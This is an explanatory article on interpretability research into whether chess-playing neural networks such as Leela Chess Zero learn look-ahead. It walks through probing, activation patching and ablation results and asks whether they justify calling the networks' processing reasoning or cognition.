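# Does look-ahead inside game-playing neural networks show that AI systems reason or have cognition?

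## What is being claimed, and about what kind of network?

Researchers have reported learned look-ahead inside neural networks that play games. A network with look-ahead represents moves some way in the future and uses those representations to choose its current move. Ordinary chess programs also look ahead, but only because programmers wrote instructions for it. The networks discussed here had no such instructions, so they acquired any look-ahead they have in training. Some people describe this look-ahead as planning, reasoning or even cognition, while others think the experiments fall well short of supporting those descriptions.

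One of the bolder descriptions comes from *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025). Cruz concluded that the chess network he examined can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. In the abstract, he presents the work as evidence that interpretability techniques (methods for working out what a network computes internally) can uncover "cognitive-like processes" in AI systems. The introduction’s phrase is "sophisticated cognitive processes", but he concedes in the conclusion that he cannot determine whether the behaviour is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching". He kept "cognitive-like processes" in the abstract when the paper appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

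These statements are consistent only if "cognitive-like" requires less than "planning" does, which may be true. Whether it is true is partly a question about words. To separate that question from the questions about chess networks, readers need to know something about what the network is and how researchers look inside it.

### The engine and the network inside it

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* divides that design into two main components, a neural network and a tree search. The network takes a position and returns two things. The policy is a probability for each legal move. The value is an estimate of how the game will end, which in Leela's case takes the form of three probabilities, for a win, a draw and a loss. (People often speak of a policy network and a value network. In Leela these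 are two output stages, or "heads", on one shared body.)

The tree search uses both outputs. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how. The search starts from the current position and walks down a tree of possible continuations, again and again. At each position on the way it gives every legal move a score and follows the move that scores highest:

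$$\text{score} = V + \frac{c \, p \, \sqrt{T}}{1 + n}$$

Here *V* is the average value of the positions the search has evaluated below that move so far, *p* is the policy's probability for the move, *n* is the number of times the search has visited the move, *T* is the total number of visits to all the moves from this position, and *c* is a weight that grows slowly as visits increase. The first term favours moves that have turned out well in the search, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability and few visits.

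To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose *c* is 2 and the search has made 100 visits from this position. One move has a policy probability of 50%, 80 visits and an average value of 0.1, so it scores 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.22. Another has a policy probability of 5%, three visits and an average value of 0, so it scores 2 × 0.05 × 10/4, or 0.25. The next walk therefore follows the second move, even though the first has a higher average value so far.

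When a walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The engine then passes the value back up the path, flipping its sign at every move because what is good for one player is bad for the other, and updates the averages. When the engine reaches its limit on time or positions, it plays the move with the most visits.

All of this is undisputedly look-ahead, and it is also search, since it compares many lines of play. But programmers wrote it, so it is not evidence of what a network can learn. For this reason, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off the tree search and studied only the network. Without the search, the network runs once on the current position and plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. (Leela Chess Zero offers this as a playing mode, "policyhead".) From here on,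 "Leela" means the policy network without the external search. Jenner and colleagues found that their results also hold for the value output, probably because the policy and value heads share a body.

Chess is a practical choice for this kind of study because people already know how to write a chess program that looks ahead, so they have some idea what to look for.

Leela plays well even without its search, though estimates of how well differ. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot on the chess site Lichess that used only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network and reached ratings above 2600, clearly below the best humans and far above most amateurs. Sandmann and colleagues ran the studied network itself on Lichess, where it played only other bots and reached ratings from about 2100 to 2300, depending on the time control. Either level is high enough to raise a question from Filan's podcast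 interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*. Jenner says there that humans and hand-written programs of similar strength have to think a great deal about future moves, and asks whether the network does something similar or is just extremely good at judging positions by rules of thumb.

"Without search" is a slightly ambiguous phrase. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses "searchless" for two ways of playing. In the first, the network evaluates the position once and plays the move its policy ranks highest. In the second, it evaluates the position after each legal move, about twenty evaluations by the paper's estimate, and plays the move with the best value. The second way is stronger (the paper's newest network is rated 2466 with it and 2374 with the first), but it includes one step of look-ahead that a programmer supplied. The look-ahead experiments concern what happens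 within a single evaluation.

### What Leela is made of

Leela is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A language model cuts its text into tokens and keeps a separate list of numbers for each one. Leela does the same with the 64 squares of the board: one token per square. It has 15 layers and, by Jenner and colleagues' count, 109 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. (Sandmann and colleagues give about 95 million for the same network. Nothing in the experiments hangs on the difference.)

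The network's activations are the numbers it computes as it runs, as opposed to its parameters. Each layer outputs 768 activations for every square. Because each square keeps its own activations through every layer, researchers can meaningfully ask what the network stores "on h4" in layer 10, for example.

Attention heads move information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information flows from one to the other, which makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head. With 24 heads in each layer, or 360 in all, the network computes about 1.5 million of these weights for each position. The policy head then scores each move using the final activations on just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Because the network ties its immediate move to particular squares in this way, Jenner and colleagues thought it might do the same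 with future moves.

Some information about the rules of chess is built into Leela. For each square, its input includes the other squares that some piece could reach from it in one move, and the software removes illegal moves before computing the final probabilities. But the input contains no future positions, so the network had to learn for itself how a move changes the board, if it learned this at all.

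The original network also receives the seven previous positions of the game. Jenner and colleagues' method needs slightly altered positions, which have no real game history. They therefore fine-tuned the network (gave it some extra training) to play the same without the history, and found no loss of strength. Cruz used this version, while Sandmann and colleagues mostly used the original.

Each move takes one forward pass, meaning one run through the 15 layers from input to output. There is no loop, so a hard position gets exactly as much computation as an easy one. After the opponent replies, Leela starts from the new position, with no activations carried over from its earlier move. Any look-ahead has to happen within those 15 layers.

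Leela learned by imitating search. An earlier Leela network played games with the help of the tree search, and the new network trained on the records. Sandmann and colleagues explain that, in each position, the policy's target for each move is the share of the search's visits that went to it. If the search spent three quarters of its visits on a knight move, the target for that move is 75%. The target for the value is the actual result of the game. Monroe and colleagues note that producing such games typically takes hundreds of network evaluations per position, and the policy has to approximate the search's result in one evaluation.

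Training Leela to predict what a search will find could have led it to compute what the search computes. But because only its output was scored, a network that reached the same probabilities by recognising familiar configurations of pieces would have done just as well, and 109 million parameters can store many of them. Knowing how Leela learned does not settle which of the two happened, so researchers have to look inside the network.

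Papers on Leela do not all study the same network, because the project keeps releasing new ones. Some recent papers study BT4, which has about 191 million parameters. The look-ahead experiments used an older, smaller network, as *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out. A finding about one may not hold for the other.

### Three ways of looking inside

Jenner and colleagues illustrate their experiments with a puzzle. White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black's one reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 and gives checkmate. The best sequence of moves for both players is the principal variation. These researchers count each player's turn as a separate move, so the knight move is the first, the pawn capture the second and the rook move the third. (On this count, the seven moves in Cruz's claim are four by the player and three by the opponent. Most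 chess players would call that four moves.)

If Leela looks ahead in this position, its activations should already contain, before the knight moves, some information about the rook going to h4.

Researchers can check for this with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to read one piece of information from the network's activations. They run the network on thousands of puzzles, record the activations, and train the probe to predict the third move from them. Then they test the probe on new puzzles. They also train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random parameters, because a probe can sometimes compute an answer that the network did not. If the probe succeeds on the real network and does much worse on the random one, the real network's activations contain information about the third move.

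Activation patching goes further and interferes with the computation. The researchers make a "corrupted" copy of the puzzle with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoils the winning move. They run the network on both versions. Then they run it on the original again, but replace the activations at one place, such as square h4 in layer 10, with those from the corrupted run, and let the rest of the pass continue. If the probability of the winning knight move falls sharply, the network's output depended on information stored at that place.

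Ablation is a blunter method, in which the researchers set part of the computation to zero and see what changes. They can zero out a whole attention head or a single weight within one, such as the weight that controls how much information flows from h4 to g6.

So a probe can show that information is there, and the two interventions can show that the output depends on whatever the researchers altered. (Whether what they altered really was "the future move" takes further argument.)

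They measure these effects in log odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 and log odds of 0. In Jenner and colleagues' main patching experiment, the log odds of the correct move fell by 1.88 on average. A fall of that size divides the odds by about 6.6, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. A move that started at 50% would fall to odds of about 0.15, or a probability of about 13%, while a move that started at 90% would fall to about 58%.

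### Six claims

With the knight puzzle in hand, it is easier to see how many different things people assert about this network. Four of the claims concern the process inside it:

- Leela encodes future moves. Before the knight moves, the activations already contain the information that the rook will go to h4.
- Leela uses what it encodes. The information about the rook helps to raise the probability of the knight move. Encoding and use together make look-ahead.
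- Leela compares alternatives. It represents where at least one other line of play leads, and the comparison affects the choice. This would be search.
- Leela plans. It forms possible sequences of moves, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result.

The remaining two claims classify the process:

- This is reasoning, which means, roughly, reaching a conclusion from other contents because they support it.
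- This is cognition, which means that it belongs to the wider class of mental information processing, along with perception and memory.

One of the process claims can be true without the others. Activations might contain information about the rook that has no effect on the move. Or the network might use the rook move without representing a second line. Jenner said in Filan's interview that the experiments do not show whether the network in effect starts from an attractive checkmate and finds the move that prepares it, or goes through several candidate moves and judges each by its follow-ups. Ideally the team would have found a clear search tree, he said, but "realistically we had to settle for something much broader". Jenner and colleagues therefore claim look-ahead along a single line and list the comparison of several lines as something they did not test. Cruz later took up that question.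 Even a network that compares two lines might not be planning, because it could favour one for some reason other than where it leads.

Cruz's caveat contains a rival explanation, "sophisticated pattern matching". He does not define the phrase, but the natural reading is a multi-move pattern, meaning a configuration of pieces that the network has learned to associate with a good move because such moves usually work out several turns later. An example might be a knight that can be sacrificed beside a hemmed-in king, with a rook free to swing across. A network that had learned this pattern could play the sacrifice correctly without ever calculating the rook move.

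Published descriptions often replace one claim with another. Monroe and colleagues summarise the 2024 experiments as evidence of "learned planning", which is more than Jenner and colleagues claimed. Jenner and colleagues open their own paper by asking whether chess networks rely on "reasoning" or on "heuristics", and look-ahead is their example of reasoning. On that usage, finding look-ahead counts as finding reasoning by definition, rather than as an experimental result.

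Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the strongest cognitive language. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, they report "reasoning pathways" and "parallel reasoning" in BT4. They define a reasoning pathway as a graph of the internal features that most affect the probability of a given move, with links for the features' effects on each other. Their procedure constructs such a graph for any position and any candidate move, so even an automatic recapture would have a reasoning pathway. "Parallel" largely means that the features behind the network's top two moves hardly overlap (about 7% on average). This shows how separately the network handles its candidate moves, but not that anything in the network reaches a conclusion because other contents support it.

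Cognition is a broader term than reasoning or planning, and it includes processes that involve neither, such as recognising a face or remembering a phone number. It may therefore be the easiest or the hardest of the six claims to satisfy, depending on what one counts as mental. Someone with a generous view could call Leela's processing cognitive even if it only matched patterns, while someone with a stricter view could accept that Leela encodes, uses, compares and plans, and still deny that a chess network reasons or has cognition. Cruz's caveat puts planning in doubt but does little to weaken the description "cognitive-like", because pattern matching is a large part of human cognition.

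## What has been found inside the chess network?

Most of the evidence about Leela comes from two papers. Jenner and colleagues ran the original experiments, and Cruz extended them to longer lines of play and to positions with two good moves. Both sets of experiments used carefully chosen puzzles, which affects what the results can show.

### How 900,000 puzzles became 22,500

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, which generates them automatically from people's games. In each puzzle only one move keeps the player's advantage, and the database lists the principal variation. Many of these puzzles are easy to solve by rules of thumb, so a network could get them right without looking ahead. To find harder ones, the researchers used Little Demon 2, a much smaller version of Leela with 390,000 parameters (less than half a percent of Leela's number). They kept a puzzle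 only if it met three conditions:

- Little Demon 2 gives none of the player's moves in the principal variation more than 10%, so the puzzle is hard.
- Leela gives every one of those moves at least 50%, so it solves the puzzle.
- Little Demon 2 gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply is obvious.

(Cruz, who reused these puzzles, gives stricter figures: 5% for the first move and 70% for the reply.)

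The researchers set the conditions on Leela and on the reply so that they would know which future move to look for. If Leela got a puzzle wrong, it might be following any of many bad lines. If the opponent had two good replies, the player's next move would depend on which one the opponent chose. In the knight puzzle, Black can only take the knight on g6, so the move to look for is rook to h4.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, met all the conditions. Most of the others dropped out because Little Demon 2 could solve them.

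The results therefore describe positions where look-ahead is especially useful, and the researchers do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In a comment on his post about the paper, Jenner wrote that the mechanisms are, anecdotally, "much less prevalent in random states", and that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in normal positions. In Filan's interview, he guessed that Leela always does some look-ahead, but that it often makes no difference because Leela has already found the move using rules of thumb.

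The team added the filter partly because of early results. They first tried ordinary puzzles, and Jenner recalls in the post that the results were very noisy and the effects often small. Removing the puzzles that the weak network could solve made the results "instantly cleaner". According to the paper, the researchers set the exact thresholds by looking at puzzles, without tuning them to the experiments. An average over these puzzles is a poor guide to how often look-ahead matters in an ordinary game, though it is reasonable to study a mechanism where it is strongest.

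Many of the puzzles that remained after filtering also involve sacrifices. In 83% of them, the player's first move and the opponent's reply land on the same square, compared with 47% in the original set. Usually this is because the player has offered a piece and the opponent has taken it, as with the knight on g6. The effects are generally much stronger in these same-square puzzles than in the rest, so the knight puzzle is a favourable example.

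### The square where the rook will land

Activation patching requires an altered copy of the puzzle that stays close to the original. If the two boards differ a lot, many activations change and researchers learn nothing specific from the experiment. Jenner and colleagues also wanted the change to spoil the winning move for a reason that a weak player would miss.

For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred altered boards, each with one change: an added pawn, a missing pawn, or another piece moved to a new square. They kept the boards on which Leela's probability for the original move fell below 10% while Little Demon 2's hardly fell (by no more than 0.2 in log odds). They rejected boards that gave the player a much better move, such as taking a queen. From the remaining boards, they picked the one on which Little Demon 2's probabilities changed least overall.

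In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, between h4 and the black king. A piece there blocks the rook's check, so White has given up a knight for nothing. The researchers reasoned that look-ahead would detect such a change, but simple rules of thumb mostly would not.

They then patched one square in one layer at a time. In early layers h6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the two boards differ only there. In late layers g6 did, also as expected, because the policy head computes the knight move's score partly from that square. But in the middle layers h4 became important, although the rook would not get there until two moves later.

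The same happened across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to about 13%. For comparison, the researchers found the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than that one, the altered square and the square where the first move lands. These maximums averaged 0.55, which would take 50% down to about 37%. This is a demanding comparison because it uses whichever other square mattered most in each puzzle.

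The effect varies a lot around the average. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles show basically no effect, even after the filtering. The team examined some of these by hand and could explain many of them, though he accepted that the explanations might not convince readers. He said that when there is an effect, it is often large, and a small intervention can cut the probability of the correct move from 50% or 60% to about 10%.

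The square of the opponent's reply did not stand out in the same way, even though the rook move makes sense only after the pawn has taken the knight. Jenner and colleagues guess that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the player's move look worse. They also don't know why the squares where moves land matter so much more than the squares where they start. Cruz later sorted puzzles like the knight sacrifice by how their starting squares overlap and found no significant difference between the groups.

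Patching shows that Leela's choice of the knight move depends on information it stores on h4, but not how that information got there. A commenter on Jenner's post objected that a network that recognised a multi-move pattern would also need to know whether the rook can use that square.

### From h4 back to g6

If information about the rook move helps to select the knight move, attention heads have to move that information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn. Patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

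Within this head, a single weight controls how much information flows from the third move's landing square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the knight puzzle). In 29.8% of puzzles, it is the largest of the head's 4,096 weights. When the researchers set only this weight to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

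L12H12 moves information from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one, which the researchers describe as moving it "backward in time". The network does all of this in one forward pass, before anyone has moved. The timing fits the patching results, in which the third-move square is important around layers 10 and 11, and after layer 12 the first-move square becomes important instead.

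One of about 1.5 million attention weights can have a strikingly large effect. Still, in most puzzles zeroing it lowers the log odds by less than 1.5, so L12H12 cannot be the whole mechanism. In puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, the comparison reverses, and zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights has a larger effect than zeroing this one. The head may have a different function in those puzzles.

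When the researchers measured effects on the value output instead, L12H12 was just as important, though another head, L14H3, stood out more. They called their findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the June 2024 preprint and "clear evidence" in the published version.

Carrying information back to g6 is useful only if the network has information about what the rook would achieve on h4. Jenner and colleagues looked for this information in attention heads they call piece-movement heads, whose attention weights closely follow the legal moves of one type of piece. They identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks by inspecting random positions. In a rook head, information flows mainly between squares a rook could travel between in one move. Such heads could provide the information that a rook on h4 would attack the black king.

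To test this, the researchers blocked information from flowing out of the third move's landing square, only in the heads for the piece making that move. In the knight puzzle, this would mean blocking the flow out of h4 in all the rook heads. They left one connection open, back to the rook's starting square on d4, so that the network could still represent the move itself and would lose only information about its consequences.

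They ran the experiment on puzzles whose principal variation continues after the third move, so that some consequences remain to work out. The knight puzzle illustrates the method but was not included, because it ends in checkmate at the third move. In 60% of the included puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking a random square, or the same square in the heads for other pieces, had little effect.

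This is a much larger intervention than the one in L12H12. For a rook, it removes about 1,800 weights across the depth of the network. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that piece-movement heads probably have many simpler uses, such as registering what the pieces attack now. But the comparisons show that similar removals elsewhere do little harm, so the network evidently relies on information about what that type of piece could do from that particular square. Lin and colleagues have since traced a related process in the newer network BT4, where attention carries information about the squares a bishop controls, which a queen needs for a checkmate in one move.

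### Reading the rook move from the activations

The interventions show that h4 matters, but they do not directly show that the network stores "rook to h4" there. For that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe. They modelled it on L12H12, which compares pairs of squares to decide where information should flow. Leaving out a constant, the probe's probability that the third move lands on square *y* is

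$$P(y) = \frac{\exp\big((U h_y)\cdot(V h_g)\big)}{\sum_z \exp\big((U h_z)\cdot(V h_g)\big)}$$

*h* with a subscript stands for the 768 activations on a square, and *g* is the square where the first move lands. The probe learns the matrices *U* and *V*, each of which compresses 768 activations into 32 numbers. To score a pair of squares, the probe multiplies the two compressed lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum in the denominator runs over all 64 squares so that the probabilities add up to 100%. In the knight puzzle, the probe takes g6 as given and scores every square paired with it. It succeeds if h4 gets the highest score. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes from.

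The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. On a copy of the network with random parameters, the same kind of probe reached 15%. That is far below 92%, though well above the 2% or so that guessing among 64 squares would give, presumably because even a random network passes on some information about the board. (In the abstract the researchers describe the 92% as accuracy in predicting the move. The accuracy they plot is for the square on which it lands.)

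These are also puzzles that Leela solves and in which the future moves are nearly forced. In other positions there might be no single third move to predict. Jenner said in Filan's interview that if the team had only the probe, he would be "pretty worried" about any claims about mechanism. The team could often harm Leela's play by removing what the probe had found from the activations, but random changes of similar size did as much harm. They also did not manage to use the probe to insert a different future move and make Leela play accordingly. Success would have been much stronger evidence.

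A second group, Sandmann and colleagues, reran all three analyses and found similar patterns, even in puzzles where Leela's late layers override the right answer.

### Longer lines of play

Cruz kept the methods but sorted the puzzles more finely. He labelled each puzzle by the squares its moves land on, numbering the squares in order of appearance. In the knight puzzle, the moves land on g6, g6 and h4, so its label is 112. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. In a 122 puzzle, the player's second move captures the piece the opponent has just moved. Longer puzzles get longer labels, such as 11234. He analysed types with at least 50 puzzles.

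Sorting the puzzles revealed large differences that an overall average hides. Patching the third move's square had the greatest effect in puzzles of type 112, less in type 123 and least in type 122. The order was the same for the fifth move, whose square mattered most when the opponent had just captured on the square of the player's previous move, as in type 11223. The order held only partly for the seventh move.

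L12H12 also has a wider role. In 11223 puzzles it carries information from the fifth move's square to both the third and the first, and in a few seven-move types it carries a little from the seventh to the first. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network has learned one mechanism that works at several distances into the future. The evidence for that is good, but puzzles of type 12334 do not fit the pattern, and in type 12344 the head seems to be doing something else entirely.

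The signal gets weaker as the moves get further ahead. The effect of patching the fifth move's square varies considerably between types of puzzle. Cruz needed new puzzles to test the seventh move, and because long ones are rare, he had to relax the conditions. The weak network could now give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and it no longer had to give the opponent's reply a high probability. Leela still had to find the first three moves, but not the fifth or seventh.

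In puzzles of type 1123456, patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and Cruz thinks this move is probably the limit of Leela's look-ahead. A probe for that square did only slightly better than one on a random network. So the figure "up to seven moves ahead" refers to the furthest move for which he could detect any effect or signal.

In 12345 puzzles, probes could find the squares of the opponent's moves with high accuracy, even though patching those squares had little effect on Leela's choice. The opponent's second reply, the fourth move, was harder to find than the player's move after it. This helps explain what puzzled Jenner and colleagues about the pawn capture. The network contains information about the opponent's replies, but it either makes little use of that information or uses it too indirectly for patching to detect.

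Cruz also compared puzzles that end in checkmate with those that do not, and found that different heads matter in each. L12H12 plays a larger part in moving information backward when the line ends in mate. L12H17, in the same layer, plays a larger part when it does not, mainly in longer puzzles. A third head, L13H3, has a similar but smaller role, and he could not work out what two other heads in layer 11 contribute. A search written by a programmer would go through the same steps whether or not the line ended in mate, so what Leela has learned seems to be more specialised.

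### Positions with two good moves

All these results concern a single line of play. In his post, Jenner describes how a network might look ahead without comparing lines. It could follow one promising line and, if that turned out badly, play a safe-looking move without examining where it leads. He strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but the team had only informal evidence of this.

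He described one such trial to Filan. The team set up a few positions in which White could start a mating attack in either of two ways. When they interfered with one starting move, Leela still rated the position as winning. When they interfered with both, the rating dropped by more than the sum of the two separate effects, as would be expected if the network treated either attack as enough to win. The team never turned the trial into a proper experiment because it is hard to find many such positions automatically.

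Cruz took a more systematic approach, looking for puzzles with two different lines, A and B, each three moves long and neither ending in checkmate. Leela had to assign a probability of at least 30% to each line's first move and at least 70% to every later move. One of the lines had to be the correct solution, and the first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares. Only around 600 of about four million Lichess puzzles qualified.

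He then patched the squares of one line, using altered boards on which both lines were spoiled, and measured the probability of the other. Disturbing the square of B's first move unsurprisingly made Leela more likely to play A. Disturbing the square of B's third move often did too, and the same held with the lines reversed. So what Leela stores about the later part of one line can affect whether it chooses the other.

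This is the best evidence that Leela compares alternatives, though the comparison may be minimal. The network's last step turns the scores of all legal moves into probabilities that add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of the others. Suppose two moves have 45% each and all the rest share 10%. If patching makes one of the two a third as likely relative to every other move, the other rises to 64% even though its own score hasn't changed. Leela may therefore be working out the two lines separately and comparing them only at the end. Cruz's ablations are consistent with this, since in these puzzles L12H12 moved information within each line but not noticeably between them.

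The samples are also small. Cruz reports results for four types of two-line puzzle, with between 36 and 111 puzzles in each. In at least half of the roughly 600 puzzles, Leela's probabilities for the two first moves were not very close. He also built a few positions by hand in which two different first moves each force mate. In these positions, L12H12 did link the squares of one line with those of the other. But Leela sometimes played neither mate, even in fairly simple positions, and a handful of constructed boards cannot show how it usually behaves.

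### What each result bears on

Of the four claims about the process inside Leela, the probes are relevant to the one about encoding. Their support for it is strong for the third move, fairly good for the fifth and very weak for the seventh. Patching and the two kinds of ablation provide evidence about the claim of use. Only the two-line puzzles and Jenner's informal trial provide evidence about the claim of comparison.

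Neither paper tests planning as a whole. The experiment on the piece-movement heads comes closest, since planning involves evaluating moves by their consequences, and those heads seem to supply information about consequences. But the experiment does not show that Leela represents the position after the rook move and evaluates it. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they lack a precise account of how the look-ahead works, and add that such an account would be further evidence for look-ahead. They also warn that chess may favour look-ahead more than other tasks do.

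Besides his doubt about pattern matching, Cruz notes that he had too few long puzzles to study every type, and that his methods may miss effects spread over many parts of the network. He patched squares and heads individually, so a faint signal at the seventh move could mean that Leela hardly looks that far ahead, or that it spreads information about that move across more of the network.

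## How much do probes and interventions prove about what a network computes?

The chess experiments show that Leela's activations contain information about the third move, and that its choice of first move depends on what it stores on the third move's square. The claim that Leela looks ahead is stronger, because it means the network works out a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Several other computations could produce similar experimental results, so the strength of the evidence for look-ahead depends on which of them the experiments rule out.

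### Decoding, removing and inserting

Probes and interventions can produce three findings. A probe may decode a future move from the network's activations. Removing or corrupting this information may harm the network's output. Inserting a different future move may make the network play the first move that would suit that future move.

An invented example shows how much these findings differ in strength. Suppose White has two possible attacks. A knight sacrifice on g6 prepares a rook move to h4, and a bishop sacrifice on c6 prepares a queen move to b7. In the current position only the rook attack works, and the network correctly plays the knight move. At least three kinds of network could do this:

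- A look-ahead network works out that the rook move is the best third move and plays the knight move because it prepares it.
- A bystander network recognises a position in which knight sacrifices on g6 tend to work. It also computes the rook move, perhaps as a by-product of estimating who will win, but does not use it to choose.
- A checklist network goes by a pattern too, but one item in the pattern is whether a rook can use h4. It stores the answer on that square.

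| Network | Can a probe decode the rook move? | Does spoiling the information hurt the knight move? | Does inserting the queen move produce the bishop move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bystander | Yes | No | No |
| Checklist | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

A probe can succeed on the checklist network because, in puzzles like these, a rook that can use h4 usually goes there. The last cell includes "usually" because insertion is not a perfect test either. If the checklist for the bishop sacrifice has an item stored on b7, researchers who insert the queen move might accidentally complete that pattern. Insertion is still much better evidence than removal, because far more changes would make a network play worse than would make it play one particular other move.

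Philosophers use similar conditions to decide whether something is a representation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three. An internal state must carry information about a fact, the system must use that information for its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the fact. Decoding is evidence that the state carries the information, and removal is evidence that the network uses it. A successful insertion would meet the third condition, because the network would store the wrong third move and make exactly the mistake that follows from it.

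*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle (here, some activations) from its content (what those activations represent). The chess experiments show which activations are the vehicle more clearly than they show what those activations represent. The activations on h4 might represent that the rook will go there, that a rook could use the square, or that the attack on the king depends on that square.

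For Leela, the evidence from decoding and removal is good. Jenner and colleagues report no insertion experiment, and Jenner told Filan in the podcast interview that the team had not managed one with their probe. Cruz's puzzles with two good lines come a little closer to insertion, but spoiling one line tends to favour the other whatever the mechanism. Lin and colleagues gradually turned internal features of the newer network BT4 up and down, and the probability of a queen capture changed almost linearly (the correlation averaged 0.9985). This gave them fine control over the present move, but they did not replace one future move with another. Experiments on networks that play Sokoban have got further with insertion.

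Researchers also use insertion to study how networks represent the present position. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) studied a language model that has to keep track of the board itself. He edited its internal board by adding a multiple of a direction found by a probe to the activations. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes how to make such an edit informative by changing the internal board to a chosen target and comparing the network's new move predictions with those the target board calls for. The equivalent for look-ahead would be to edit the network's representation of the third move and check its prediction for the first.

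### Pins, forks and placebo directions

Even an intervention with a clear effect can mislead. In chess, a piece is in an absolute pin when it cannot legally move because it shields its king from attack. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, looked for representations of pins in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer that plays without search. A probe for whether a position contained a pin performed well above several baselines, including an untrained network and random labels.

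The researchers then took the average difference between activations with and without a pin, and used this "pin direction" to alter the network's activations. This changed the network's estimate of the position's value, as we would expect if it uses information about pins. They also tried a placebo, a direction for the broader fact that a king and a long-range piece (a queen, rook or bishop) stand on the same line. An equally large change along the placebo direction had a bigger effect, even though the two directions were nearly at right angles.

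The intervention rarely changed the network's recommended move. It much more often shifted the network's value estimate from one of its possible ranges to another. The probe also worked best at a different layer from the one where the intervention had the most effect, both in this network and in a version with 9 million parameters.

Jenner and colleagues' patching results stand up fairly well to the same criticisms. They measured the probability of a move rather than a general evaluation, and their comparison of h4 with other squares served as a placebo test for location. They had no similar placebo for content, such as a fact about h4 that is related to the attack but is not the future move. A fall in log odds also doesn't always change the network's choice, since a move that drops from 90% to 58% still ranks first. Sandmann and colleagues did count changes of choice, using puzzles in which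 the right move ranked first just before Leela's last layer and patching had shown look-ahead. Zeroing the one weight in L12H12 moved the right move out of first place in 29.9% of them. Leela finally plays a different move in all of these puzzles, so the figure may differ for puzzles it solves.

Another chess project, which studied a transformer trained to imitate human players (Maia-3), had to revise its account of what an attention head does. *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork?* reported strong correlational evidence that the network settles on knight forks (knight moves that attack two pieces at once) just after the attention step in block 5. Causal tests seemed to confirm that one head there was a fork detector. *Fork around and find out part 3* then used purpose-built tests and found that the head mainly suppresses pointless knight moves. Forks stood out because the head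 was not suppressing them. The account of L12H12, the head that seems to carry information "backward in time", could need a similar correction.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction precisely defines what it means for a network to run a given algorithm. It matches parts of the network to the algorithm's variables, so that changing a part has the same result as changing the corresponding variable.

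The look-ahead algorithm needs only two variables. *T* is the best third move in the position, and *F* is the chosen first move, which the algorithm sets to whatever move prepares *T*. Take two versions of the invented position, in both of which the knight and bishop sacrifices are legal:

- In position 1 the rook attack works, so *T* is rook to h4 and *F* is knight to g6.
- In position 2 the queen attack works, so *T* is queen to b7 and *F* is bishop to c6.

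If we run the algorithm on position 1 but set *T* to its value from position 2, the algorithm outputs bishop to c6, even though that is a bad move in position 1.

To do the same to the network, researchers have to decide which activations stand for *T*. Suppose they choose those on h4 and b7 in layer 10. They run the network on position 1 and replace these activations with the ones from position 2. If the network runs the algorithm and they have chosen the right activations, the network should also play bishop to c6.

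Geiger and colleagues express the general condition as

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

*L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, and *i* is an intervention on the network. The map *ω* gives the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and *τ* translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as running the algorithm under the corresponding intervention. Strictly, this has to hold for every intervention that *ω* covers. In practice, researchers test many pairs of inputs and report the percentage of pairs on which the two outputs agree.

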